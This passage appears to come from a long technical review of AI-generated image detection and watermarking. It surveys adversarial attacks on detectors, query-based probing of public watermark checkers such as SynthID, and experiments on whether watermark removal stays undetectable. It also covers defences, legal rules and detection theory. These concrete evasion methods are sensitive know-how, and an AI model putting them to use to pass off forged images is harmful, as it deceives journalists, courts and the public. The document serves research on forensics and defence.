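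Some detectors don't have a trained classifier that a company could keep secret. They use a latent diffusion model's autoencoder, the encoder E and decoder D that convert a picture into a latent and back. Pictures from that model usually come through this process with less change than real photographs do. The detector therefore measures the reconstruction error

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

where d is a measure of visible difference, and flags pictures with a low error. The forger looks for a small change that makes the error larger.

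Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) point out in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that anyone who made a picture with an open model already has its autoencoder. In effect, the forger has white-box access without seeing the detector. They altered only the fakes, 300 pictures from three generators, and tested three reconstruction-based detectors. The AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255. Attacks on one autoencoder also worked when the detector used another. A company could keep its autoencoder private, but then outside examiners couldn't use it for detection either.

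The table compares results by level of access. The budget is the largest change to any colour value, in levels out of 255.

| What the forger has | Study | Budget | Pictures altered | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | Carlini and Farid | 1 | Fakes | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| The detector | Eddoubi and colleagues, seven detectors | 16 | Both kinds | About 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
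| The generator's autoencoder | Demchenko and colleagues, three detectors | 3 or 4 | Fakes | Varied by generator | Generally 0.5 or less |
| One substitute | Carlini and Farid | 1 | Fakes | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| One substitute | Mavali and colleagues, average of four detectors | 8 | Both kinds | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Several substitutes | Mavali and colleagues, average of four detectors | 8 | Both kinds | 0.88 | 0.00 |
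| Several substitutes | Eddoubi and colleagues, seven detectors | 16 | Both kinds | About 0.7 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Several substitutes | Eddoubi and colleagues, five independent detectors | 16 | Both kinds | 0.70 to 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.67 |
| Several substitutes | Mavali and colleagues, the commercial service Hive | 8 | Both kinds | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Up to 500 queries | Mavali and colleagues, average of four detectors | 8 | Both kinds | 0.88 | 0.74 |

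The Hive result is the closest to what a real forger would face, and it is much less extreme than the laboratory results. Mavali and colleagues tested 200 pictures on Hive, as many as its rate limits allowed. On one of the two collections, Hive still flagged 82% of the altered fakes at the threshold the company recommends. Much of the fall in AUC on that collection came from real photographs that the attack had made look fake. Eddoubi and colleagues tried 50 altered fakes on two commercial services. Hive's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%, and Sightengine's fell from 66% to zero. So keeping a detector private helps some companies much more than others.

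### Compression after the attack

A forger's picture may also have to survive a social network's processing before a detector sees it. Carlini and Farid's first attack made changes so small that saving the picture as an ordinary file erased them. When they restricted the changes to whole brightness levels, the changes survived.

Mavali and colleagues simulated two levels of processing. At the typical level, they shrank each picture to 75% of its size and saved it as a JPEG at quality 50. At the severe level, they combined blurring, noise, shrinking to half size and JPEG compression at quality 20. The table gives the average AUC of their four detectors.

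| Attack | No processing | Typical | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| One substitute | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Several substitutes | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Several substitutes, with random resizing during the attack | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Up to 500 queries | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Processing weakens most of the attacks, but it also weakens the detectors. Under severe processing, they have trouble recognizing even a fake that the forger hasn't altered. A forger who expects the processing can randomly resize the picture in each round of the attack, so that the final changes don't depend on exact pixel positions. After typical processing, that attack left the detectors with an average accuracy of 10%, so they caught at most about a fifth of the fakes.

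Eddoubi and colleagues did not try to make their altered pictures withstand processing. JPEG compression at quality 75 restored much of the CLIP-based detectors' performance but little of the convolutional detectors'. Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels undid much more of the attack, though it also removed most of their content. In attacks on reconstruction-based detectors, Demchenko and colleagues found that very light compression helped the examiner slightly, but heavier compression cancelled this benefit.

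An examiner can't rely on a social network's compression to remove a forger's changes, because compression strong enough to do that is likely to remove many of the traces that the detector needs.

### Learning by asking

In the simplest query attack, which Carlini and Farid describe, someone who needs a profile photograph can upload one generated face after another, without altering any of them, until one passes. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, this takes ten uploads on average.

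To disguise one particular picture, the forger can estimate the gradient from the detector's scores. The forger moves the picture slightly in some direction u, then equally far in the opposite direction, and compares the results:

slope along u ≈ [f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] / 2h

where h is the size of the step. Measuring every colour value of a 224-by-224 picture separately would take about 300,000 queries, so practical attacks change many values at once and accept a rougher estimate. With a limit of 500 queries, this was one of the weakest attacks in Mavali and colleagues' tests.

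Levy and Liebmann (2024), in *Nearly Solved?*, used a method modelled on evolution. They made ten altered versions of a picture, kept the five with the best scores, combined and randomly changed these to make new ones, and repeated this for up to 100 generations. At about 1,010 queries per batch of pictures, the attack succeeded on roughly 70% of the fakes that one detector had caught and 30% of those that a CLIP-based detector had caught. Before the attack, the two detectors were only 69% and 61% accurate.

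Other attacks reduce the number of directions to search. *TIGA*, by Du, Bao and colleagues (2026), uses the gradients of several substitute detectors to choose promising directions, then queries the real detector to see which work. It alters the picture while a diffusion model is generating it. *Take Fake as Real* (2024) describes a search over combinations of blur, compression, noise and spots of light, which have far fewer settings than a picture has pixels.

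These attacks rely on detailed scores, so one defence is to return only "fake" or "not fake", which hides the small improvements that guide the search. A forger can still use these results to train a substitute detector. In *GradEscape* (2025), a study of text detectors, 2,000 such results were enough to build a substitute that worked almost as well as having the detector itself.

Query limits slow attacks that rely on repeatedly querying the detector, and an operator can also look for suspicious patterns. Most query attacks submit many slightly different versions of one picture. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a system that stores earlier queries and detects such a sequence after 20 to 45 queries on average, depending on the dataset. The system protected general image classifiers, not forensic detectors, but the attacks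 it caught work in much the same way as attacks on forensic detectors. A forger might avoid it by spreading queries over many accounts or by succeeding in fewer than 20 queries.

Some services can also punish failed attempts. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that in existing attacks based on yes-or-no answers, about half the queries get flagged. On a social network, a forger with that many flagged uploads could lose their account. The paper therefore proposes attacks that count flagged queries more heavily than others and make fewer of them.

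A third defence is to make the detector partly random. If its answers vary slightly each time, the forger can't easily tell whether a small change helped. But the forger can repeat a query and average the answers, and quadrupling the number of repeats halves the noise. The randomness also affects honest users, who may get different verdicts on the same picture.

Carlini and Farid suggested testing randomized smoothing, a stronger form of randomness that adds a large amount of noise to every pixel before classification. The detector averages its results over many noisy copies of the image, and a sufficiently small alteration provably can't change the outcome, even if the forger knows exactly how the detector works. However, noise also hides faint traces, as the diffusion attack on tampered photographs showed, so a smoothed detector might resist attack and still catch few fakes.

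### A watermark checker for everyone

Anyone can query a public verification tool, including a forger. Google opened its SynthID checker to everyone in October 2026, after previously limiting the site to selected testers. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as an easy way to find out whether content came from Google's tools or its partners'. Wider access is useful to fact-checkers, who relied on a similar public tool from OpenAI to check the first McConnell picture.

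Google has adopted several of the defences against query attacks. For an image, the checker reports only whether it found a watermark, not a score. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google sets daily limits, bans bulk checking by software, and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. If similar images have similar fingerprints, this could help Google notice someone testing many versions of the same image. Users must also sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). Simons objects that verification should be as easy as possible and that this requirement shuts out people without such an account.

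For video and audio, the checker also marks the segments that carry a watermark. This helps a journalist who suspects that someone has inserted a few generated seconds into real footage, but it also shows a forger which segments still have a detectable watermark.

The restrictions make it hard to estimate gradients or train a substitute, but they do much less to stop a forger who already has a removal method and only wants to know whether it worked. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, being able to check ten attempts raises the forger's chance of getting a clean picture to publish from 30% to about 97%. Google has allowed about ten image checks a day in its Gemini app. According to Rijo, Google says people make a million verification requests every day, so ten from one forger would be hard to notice.

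A forger can also use the checks to limit the damage to the picture. If stronger processing always makes the watermark harder to find, ten yes-or-no answers can identify the weakest effective setting out of 1,024. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) measured a similar effect for text watermarks. Attackers who could see a yes-or-no verdict tried increasingly strong changes and stopped at the first that worked, so they altered the text less than attackers who had to guess. The verdicts did not help them plant a false watermark. Attackers who could see inside the detector removed nearly every watermark and successfully planted false ones up to 79% of the time.

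Researchers have already used public verification this way, as in the SynthID tests by Cao and colleagues. Google could have made those tests harder by closing Gemini's public check, but journalists would also have lost access to it.

### Secrecy, courts and the law

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Carlini and Farid apply the same standard to detectors and reject "security through obscurity" as a defence.

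A watermark can at least partly meet this standard, but a passive detector has no equivalent of a key. Even if a company hides the detector's parameters, a forger can train a substitute on public pictures.

Secrecy still has some value. The results for Hive suggest that forgers do worse against a detector they can't inspect, and the company can change it without telling them. But a leak or a good substitute can end this advantage without the company noticing. Mavali and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't depend on secrecy, replacing the CLIP model inside one detector with a version trained to resist small changes. The AUC rose from almost zero to 0.72 under their strongest attack, but fell from 0.91 to 0.84 on unaltered pictures. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

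Secrecy is also hard to keep in court, as Böhme and Kirchner warned. US federal judges may consider whether experts have tested a technique, whether they have published it and how often it is wrong. A court can let the defence's expert examine a detector under a confidentiality order, but its details could still leak, especially if the same company testifies in many cases.

The law now requires some openness about watermarks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. The article doesn't explicitly require a public detection tool.

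California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users to offer a free, public tool that checks whether their own system created or altered an image, video or recording. They must also embed a hidden disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible.

These two duties are in tension, because a forger can use the public tool to test ways of removing the disclosure. The act also requires providers to let other software call the tool, which could make such testing faster. But it allows reasonable limits on access in response to demonstrable security risks, so a provider can restrict the number of queries. Because the duty to offer a public tool covers only the provider's own content, a company that also runs a passive detector for other people's images can keep that detector private.

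## How far the forger may alter the content

Even a forger who knows everything about a detector has to keep the content usable. The forger's fidelity budget is how far the content can change before it stops serving its purpose. If removing a particular trace always required a larger change than this budget allows, an examiner could publish the test for that trace and still rely on it.

### The source identification game

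*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) analyzes when this happens in a simplified contest called the source identification game. One source produces genuine sequences of symbols and another produces fakes. For an image, the symbols could be pixel brightness values. The forger may alter the fakes, and then the examiner receives a sequence of n symbols and has to decide whether it is genuine. Both players know how often each source produces each symbol, and each chooses a strategy without seeing the other's.

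The examiner must keep the false positive rate at or below 2^(−λn), where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. With λ = 0.001 and n = 10,000 pixels, the limit is about 0.1%. The forger may change the content by an average of at most L per symbol. Within these rules, the examiner tries to minimize the chance of missing a fake, and the forger tries to maximize it.

The examiner may use only the frequency of each symbol, not the order. For long sequences, the examiner's best strategy, whatever the forger does, is to compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and those of genuine content, and to accept the sequence if the divergence is below a threshold. The forger can therefore predict this strategy, and alters the content within the permitted limit to make the divergence as small as possible.

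The largest distortion at which the examiner can still reliably tell the sources apart is the security margin. Barni and Tondi prove that it equals the earth mover distance between the two distributions. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, this distance is the least work that turns one row into the other, counting the amount of earth times how far it moves. For brightness levels it is

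margin = Σ |F(i) − G(i)|

where F(i) is the share of the fake's pixels at level i or darker, G(i) is the same share for genuine images, and the sum runs over all levels. Here is an example with four grey levels.

| Level | Genuine | Fake | Genuine, this level or darker | Fake, this level or darker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
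| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

To match the genuine frequencies, the forger brightens 15% of the pixels from level 0 to 1, 20% from level 1 to 2, and 15% from level 2 to 3. This changes half of the pixels by one level each, so the margin is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.5 levels per pixel.

The forger wins only with a budget of 0.5 or more. The altered fakes then have exactly the same frequencies as genuine images, and the examiner has no other evidence. If the budget is smaller, the examiner can make both error rates as small as they like by using enough pixels.

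The same amount of random damage may not help the forger at all. Suppose a fake source produces ones half of the time and zeros otherwise, while the genuine source produces ones 80% of the time. A forger who deliberately changes 30% of the symbols from zeros to ones makes the two indistinguishable. But noise that flips 30% of the symbols at random turns about as many ones into zeros as zeros into ones, so about half of the symbols are still ones. This holds for any amount of such noise, so the test still distinguishes the two sources.

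### What the model leaves out

The result applies to very long sequences. In a short one, the forger can succeed even with a budget below the margin. Suppose the forger in the grey-level example may change pixels by 0.4 levels on average, and the examiner measures average brightness with a false positive rate of 1%. The examiner would catch about 5% of the altered fakes in a patch of 100 pixels, 71% in a patch of 1,000, and nearly all in a patch of 10,000. A forger who alters one face in a crowd is therefore harder to catch than one who fakes the whole picture.

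The model also assumes that the sources are memoryless, meaning that each pixel is independent of the others. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are usually alike, but the examiner in the game can't use this because they see only first-order statistics, the frequencies of single values. If a forger brightened random pixels in a clear sky, the frequencies might match, but a test that compared neighbouring pixels would find the speckle. Matching the frequencies of pixel pairs requires at least as much alteration as matching those of single values, so the margin may be larger against an examiner who checks pairs. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, expect their analysis to extend to higher-order statistics, but leave this and sources with memory to future work.

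In another respect, the model overstates the examiner's advantage. It assumes that all genuine images have the same frequencies, but a photograph of snow and one of a street at night have very different ones. A forger only has to make a fake resemble some plausible photograph, which may require much less change than matching the average of all photographs.

Real players also have to learn the genuine frequencies from samples. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) finds that this favours the forger. But their 2014 paper shows that the margin stays the same, and only the speed at which the errors shrink changes. The margin falls if the forger can tamper with the examiner's samples. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) finds that, with such tampering, replacing samples helps the forger more than adding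 false ones.

Tondi and colleagues also consider someone who alters genuine content as well as fakes, for instance to discredit real photographs. For distortion measures that behave like ordinary distances, the examiner loses once the distortion budgets for genuine and fake content add up to the earth mover distance. In the grey-level example, a budget of 0.25 levels for each would be enough.

For most pixel-level traces, these refinements matter less than the size of the budget. Viewers can't see a change of half a level in a picture with 256 levels. Carlini and Farid defeated a detector by changing colour values by a single level, and the noise that hid contrast enhancement was about as faint. Any security margin for such traces is far smaller than the change a forger can make unnoticed.

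### Measuring the damage

How much a forger may alter the content depends on how the researcher measures distortion. In the grey-level example, the forger could also match the genuine frequencies by moving 15% of the pixels from level 0 to level 3 and 5% from level 1 to level 2.

| Measure | Many small changes | Fewer large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, in levels | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average squared change | 0.5 | 1.4 |
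| Largest change, in levels | 1 | 3 |
| Share of pixels changed | 50% | 20% |

The two attacks are equal by the first measure. The second and third favour small changes, and the last favours large ones. For image forensics, Barni and Tondi suggest limiting the largest change, because this keeps the altered picture looking similar to the original.

Many image researchers instead report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

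PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared change, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If the brightness values of genuine and fake images follow two bell curves, the security margin in squared error has a simple form:

margin = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the average brightness and σ the spread. Suppose genuine images have an average of 120 and a spread of 50, and the fakes have 118 and 47. The margin is 4 + 9 = 13, which corresponds to a PSNR of 37 decibels. Few viewers would notice such a change, but it is enough to match the two distributions exactly.

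PSNR does not depend on what the changed pixels show. Brightening a whole picture by 5 levels gives a PSNR of 34 decibels. So does changing 1% of the pixels by 50 levels, which could be enough to alter the date on a newspaper. LPIPS, another common measure, compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures. It tends to agree better with human judgement, but it also measures resemblance rather than meaning.

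A small measured distance doesn't guarantee a good picture either. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) compares ways of flipping the bits of a watermark in a generator's latent. The method that flipped the most bits for a given distance failed to produce high-quality images, so the researchers did not use it in practice.

Böhme and Kirchner's rule that an attacked picture J must show the same scene as the original I is about meaning. They write it as

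|dist(I, N) − dist(J, N)| < d

where N is the real or imaginary scene, dist measures how far a picture's meaning departs from it, and d is a tolerance that depends on the quality of the poorer picture. They concede that meaning depends on context and is hard to formalize, and simply assume that someone can measure it. In practice, this usually means asking people, or a model that stands in for them, whether the picture still shows the same thing.

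A loose measure of distortion makes an attack look stronger than it is. In the proof that strong watermarks are impossible, for instance, the quality oracle compares the picture only with the prompt. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) describes an extreme case where the attacker discards the marked picture and generates a new one from the same context. If the distortion limit allows this, none of the watermark's information survives the attack, but the original picture is lost too.

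### Errors in the scene

A forger is more likely to exceed the allowed amount of change when removing a trace that is part of the scene. A misplaced shadow may cover thousands of pixels, and moving it changes what the picture shows. Such errors also remain detectable in poor-quality images. Böhme and Kirchner note that an examiner may still be able to detect inconsistent lighting in a scan of a printed newspaper photograph.

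Some of the tests are geometric. Parallel edges, such as the rows of windows on a building, should meet at a single vanishing point when an examiner extends them. If the sun or one lamp lights a scene, lines from points on the shadows through the points that cast them should also meet at a single point.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, trained three classifiers on geometric information from pictures instead of the pictures themselves. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the scene, and the third a map of its perspective. They tested these on pictures that a pixel-based classifier had misjudged or could not decide about. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, depending on the classifier and the type of scene. If the scores followed bell curves, the classifiers would catch between about 7% and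 63% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. Even the weaker result is useful, because the pixel-based classifier had failed on these pictures.

The generators in that study date from 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares pictures of a university presentation made from the same prompt by leading generators released between March 2022 and November 2025, and finds that realism improved rapidly. Detection rates may therefore be lower for current generators than for those in the study.

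The evidence on newer generators is less direct. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares general detectors by average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real pictures. FOX, the best detector on GPT-Image-2, scored 85.3 out of 100 on that generator, 95.4 on Nano Banana Pro and 100 on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. FakeVLM, a detector built on a language model, fell from 71.1 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 42.3 on GPT-Image-2 and 40.8 on Nano Banana Pro. These detectors can use pixel traces as well as the scene, so the scores don't isolate geometric errors. One sample explanation in the paper cites light that doesn't match the night sky and a missing shadow on a rock, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the detector reached its verdict that way.

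In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) tested the physical reasoning itself. They rendered 500 sets of scenes, each with one correct image and ten versions with different errors, such as a floating object or a missing reflection. After training on some of the sets, the vision-language model LLaVA recognized 99.6% of the faulty images in new scenes. But it also found errors in 14% of the correct ones, which would be far too many false alarms for a newsroom.

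LLaVA was worse at naming the error. It scored 64.0% on a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, compared with 82.0% for people. When Esfahani and colleagues produced the same kinds of error by a different method, the model's score fell to 40.8%. It had apparently learned some side effects of the first method along with the physics. On a separate benchmark for image-editing models, it answered correctly 38.6% of the time, or 49.1% after extra training on edited images.

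People's success at spotting fakes varies widely. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 54% among 165 people who judged difficult real and Midjourney pictures. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that, on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, people in their twenties were right about 88% of the time and those in their sixties about 66%. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance. These studies measure what people notice by looking, and Pavão's participants averaged 7.3 seconds per picture. An examiner who spends an hour drawing lines through shadows may do much better.

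### Repairing the scene

A forger can correct many scene errors by having a model regenerate the picture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenShield*, built a model that describes what looks wrong in a generated image, repaints it, and repeats this until it finds nothing to correct. They tested it and several other editors on faulty images. The table gives the share of images in which GPT-5.2 still found each kind of fault after editing. The last column gives the average for 20 volunteers who judged 50 of the images.

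| Editor | Structure | Physics | Distortion | Average | Average, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, an open model | 70% | 69% | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-Image | 24% | 13% | 34% | 24% | 23% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 22% | 21% | 29% | 24% | 25% |
| GenShield, one repair | 18% | 21% | 30% | 23% | 19% |
| GenShield, repeated repairs | 13% | 10% | 21% | 15% | 16% |

GenShield is BAGEL trained further on pairs of faulty and corrected images, and this training made a large difference. The commercial editors also left few visible faults, and a forger can try several times and keep the best result.

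But Xu and colleagues tested only whether a judge still noticed a fault. A shadow that looks right may still fail an examiner's measurements. The researchers also computed automatic scores by comparing each picture with the description "A picture taken by a camera", rather than with the picture before the repair. BAGEL did slightly better than the original Nano Banana on one score, although BAGEL's results had almost three times as many faults.

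Other tools target particular errors. With *ControlVP* (2025), a user marks the outlines of buildings and the desired vanishing point, and the system redraws the picture to fit. Xu and colleagues describe HumanRefiner, which uses plausible skeleton poses to find deformed bodies and then regenerates those bodies.

Repairing a fake can create new evidence. Xu and colleagues note that repainting a single region often leaves seams around it. Using one of Google's or OpenAI's editors may also add a SynthID watermark to a picture that had none.

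A contradiction with a checkable fact is harder to repair when the forger's story depends on that fact. The maker of the first McConnell picture could have regenerated the tubes that blended into one another without changing the story. But if a video had shown the senator giving a speech at the time, the forger could have removed the contradiction only by changing the story. The examiner has to find such independent evidence first, however. A checkable detail in the picture itself is weaker evidence, since a forger could copy a newspaper page like the one in McConnell's hand into a fake.

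### Asking for the original file

An examiner who can request a less processed file can limit the forger's options without inventing a new test. Böhme and Kirchner distinguish original images, plausible images that have been through legitimate processing, and manipulated ones. Whether a plausible image is good enough depends on the situation. In their traffic-accident example, a party that doubts the emailed JPEGs can demand the raw files, in which any trace of compression would be suspicious.

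Demanding the raw file changes what counts as normal, so a forger who could have shrunk and compressed the picture to destroy faint traces now has to produce a full-size file with convincing sensor noise and a convincing colour pattern. The examiner also has more pixels to test. In the grey-level example, the extra pixels raised the detection rate from 5% to nearly 100%. If the raw file no longer exists, a larger or less compressed copy can still help for the same reason.

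Publishers can set such conditions in advance. Böhme and Kirchner note that glossy magazines may refuse photographs that have lost any quality but allow basic colour enhancement, and that some scientific journals have rules about acceptable processing.

A newsroom that finds a picture on an anonymous account may have nobody to ask for the original. Honest photographers also delete originals, and many never save raw files, so failure to produce one is only weak evidence of forgery. Photographing a fake on a screen, which gets it past a signing camera, can also work here, and Böhme and Kirchner acknowledge this as a blind spot in their theory. The new file has real sensor noise and no camera compression, but any errors in the scene remain.

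## Whether the removal itself can be hidden

A forger can often remove a watermark or a pixel trace without visibly changing the picture, but the removal may be detectable. In the contest over JPEG traces, each side found new weaknesses in the other's latest method, so the advantage went to whoever moved last. Researchers can now use experiments on watermark removers to follow several successive rounds of such a contest, and to ask whether a forger could end it with a removal that leaves no trace.

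### What a successful removal requires

In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese note that someone who removes a watermark usually wants to pass the picture off as ordinary content. The picture remains suspect if an examiner can tell that it has been through a watermark remover. Removing the watermark does not by itself provide forensic stealth, which means that nobody can tell the remover's output from ordinary pictures.

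Let x_w be the watermarked picture and x_a the version the forger publishes. The removal succeeds only if the same picture meets three conditions:

Verify(x_a; k) = 0

d(x_a, x_w) ≤ τ

D_t(x_a) = 0

The verifier, which has the key k, must find no watermark. The visible change d must stay within the fidelity budget τ. Goonatilake and Ateniese measured d with LPIPS and chose a τ of 0.35 for their experiments. A forensic detector D with threshold t must also not identify the picture as a remover's output.

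Fooling one detector doesn't prove stealth, because a better detector may exist. The formal definition therefore uses a guessing game. The examiner first studies many labelled examples of clean pictures and of the remover's output, then sees one new picture and guesses which kind it is. The examiner's advantage is

2 · |Pr(correct guess) − ½|

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A remover is stealthy if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. An experiment can show that a remover fails this definition, but not that it meets it.

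A removal trace also shows only that someone used a remover, not that the picture had a watermark. If a watermark is undetectable without the key, running marked and unmarked pictures through the same remover can't make them distinguishable, since otherwise anyone could detect the watermark by applying the remover first. Someone could therefore try to discredit a genuine photograph by running it through a remover and letting an examiner find the trace.

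### Six removers and 750 pictures

Goonatilake and Ateniese tested six watermark removers, including UnMarker, two methods that regenerate the picture with a diffusion model (WatermarkAttacker and CtrlRegen+), and the random walk from the proof that strong watermarks are impossible. For each remover, they trained a standard image-recognition network to tell its output from clean pictures. They set the thresholds on separate data to allow 1% false positives.

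The detectors caught between 99.1% and 99.95% of the removers' output, and at least 94% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A single detector trained on all six removers caught 97.6%, and 82.4% at the 0.1% rate.

They then ran each of five removers on 150 watermarked pictures and checked every result against all three conditions. The code for the sixth remover, Boundary Leakage, was not available. The "first two" column shows how many pictures lost the watermark and stayed within the fidelity budget, which is the usual definition of success.

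| Remover | Watermark gone | Within fidelity budget | First two | Not recognized as processed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1 | 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk | 150 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the 750 pictures met all three conditions. This result slightly overstates how decisive the forensic detectors were, because 433 pictures had already failed one of the other conditions. But the detectors caught 316 of the remaining 317, which most earlier studies would have counted as successes.

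A detector can score well for irrelevant reasons, so the researchers checked whether this one did. The processed files were larger on average, and file size alone gave an AUC of 0.765 for UnMarker. When they saved every picture as an uncompressed bitmap of the same size, file size could no longer separate processed from unprocessed pictures, and the detector did just as well as before.

It is harder to tell whether the detectors recognize watermark removal or any heavy use of a generative model. WatermarkAttacker removed almost no watermarks, yet its output was still easy to spot, so the detectors clearly respond to the processing whether or not it removes the watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese also applied lighter versions of the same operations to clean pictures, for example repainting about 2% of the pixels, and the detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them. The detectors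 therefore don't react to every use of a generative model, but this test doesn't show whether they would flag a picture that an honest photographer had sharpened in full with a diffusion model.

Recompression is a more immediate problem. For UnMarker, an earlier version of the detector gave these results:

| JPEG quality after removal | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
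|---|---|---|---|
| Not recompressed | 0.999 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 90 | 0.997 | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| 85 | 0.994 | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| 75 | 0.977 | 74.5% | 28.2% |

At quality 85, the detector misses more than 70% of the processed pictures at the strictest threshold, even though its AUC is still nearly perfect. Simulating a social network by compressing each picture twice and resizing it in between reduced the AUC for UnMarker to 0.766. If the scores followed bell curves, a detector with that AUC would catch about 10% of the pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. The other five removers stayed easy to detect, with AUCs of at least 0.995. Training on recompressed pictures might recover some of the loss for UnMarker, but the researchers did not test this.

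### Attacking the detector, then retraining it

In the experiments so far, the forger has ignored the forensic detector. Goonatilake and Ateniese next gave the forger full access to it. They took 6,000 pictures that CtrlRegen+ had processed and used the detector's gradient to change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The detector classified 99.97% of the altered pictures as clean.

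The examiner then trained a new detector on the altered pictures. It learned to recognize the small changes that had made the old detector fail, and it separated the altered pictures from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000.

Later attacks succeeded less often. In each of three further rounds, the researchers attacked the newest detector with full access to it, and only 0.35%, 0.63% and 1.38% of the pictures evaded detection. This is surprising, since neural networks without special protection usually fall to such attacks. The new detectors may have learned to recognize the attack's characteristic noise, which every repetition of the attack adds again. Their gradients may also have misled the attack, a problem that *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) found in many image detectors. In that paper, starting the attack from a random point was enough to get around the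 problem. Until someone tries stronger attacks on the retrained detectors, the low evasion rates are weaker evidence than the perfect AUC.

The experiment also gave the examiner thousands of examples of the forger's new method. An examiner with only a single published picture would have to guess the method and reproduce it. The researchers didn't run the watermark verifier on the altered pictures, so the 99.97% figure measures only evasion of the detector.

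In another experiment, the forger tried to meet all three conditions without access to the examiner's detector. The forger ran the random walk for 200 steps, with three candidate edits at each step. Among the edits that passed the walk's usual quality check, the search favoured those that two substitute detectors rated least like a remover's output. At the end, the forger kept the version within the fidelity budget that the substitutes rated most ordinary.

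The search failed on all 30 pictures the researchers tried. It removed the watermark from 26, but the examiner's detector flagged all of those. The other four passed the detector but still had their watermarks. Goonatilake and Ateniese can't tell whether the walk never produced a suitable picture or the substitutes failed to recognize one. With only 30 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%.

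SDEdit, an ordinary diffusion-based editing method, came closest to avoiding detection. The best of four detectors reached an AUC of 0.937 on its output. If the scores followed bell curves, that detector would catch roughly 44% of the edited pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. About two thirds of a sample of the edited pictures stayed within the fidelity budget. The researchers did not check how many would have lost a watermark.

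### How much the examiner has to know

These detection rates depend on the examiner knowing which remover the forger used. Each specialized detector was trained on about 7,000 to 55,000 examples of one remover's output. Two other studies cover cases where the examiner has fewer examples or doesn't know the remover.

*RemTraceNet* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on only 100 processed pictures per removal method, across 23 methods and ten watermarks. The detectors caught between 83% and 88% of processed pictures on average, at a false positive rate of 1%. Going from 10 to 100 training pictures raised the detection rate by 16 to 26 percentage points, while going to 200 added at most about four more. An examiner can easily produce 100 examples if the remover is public.

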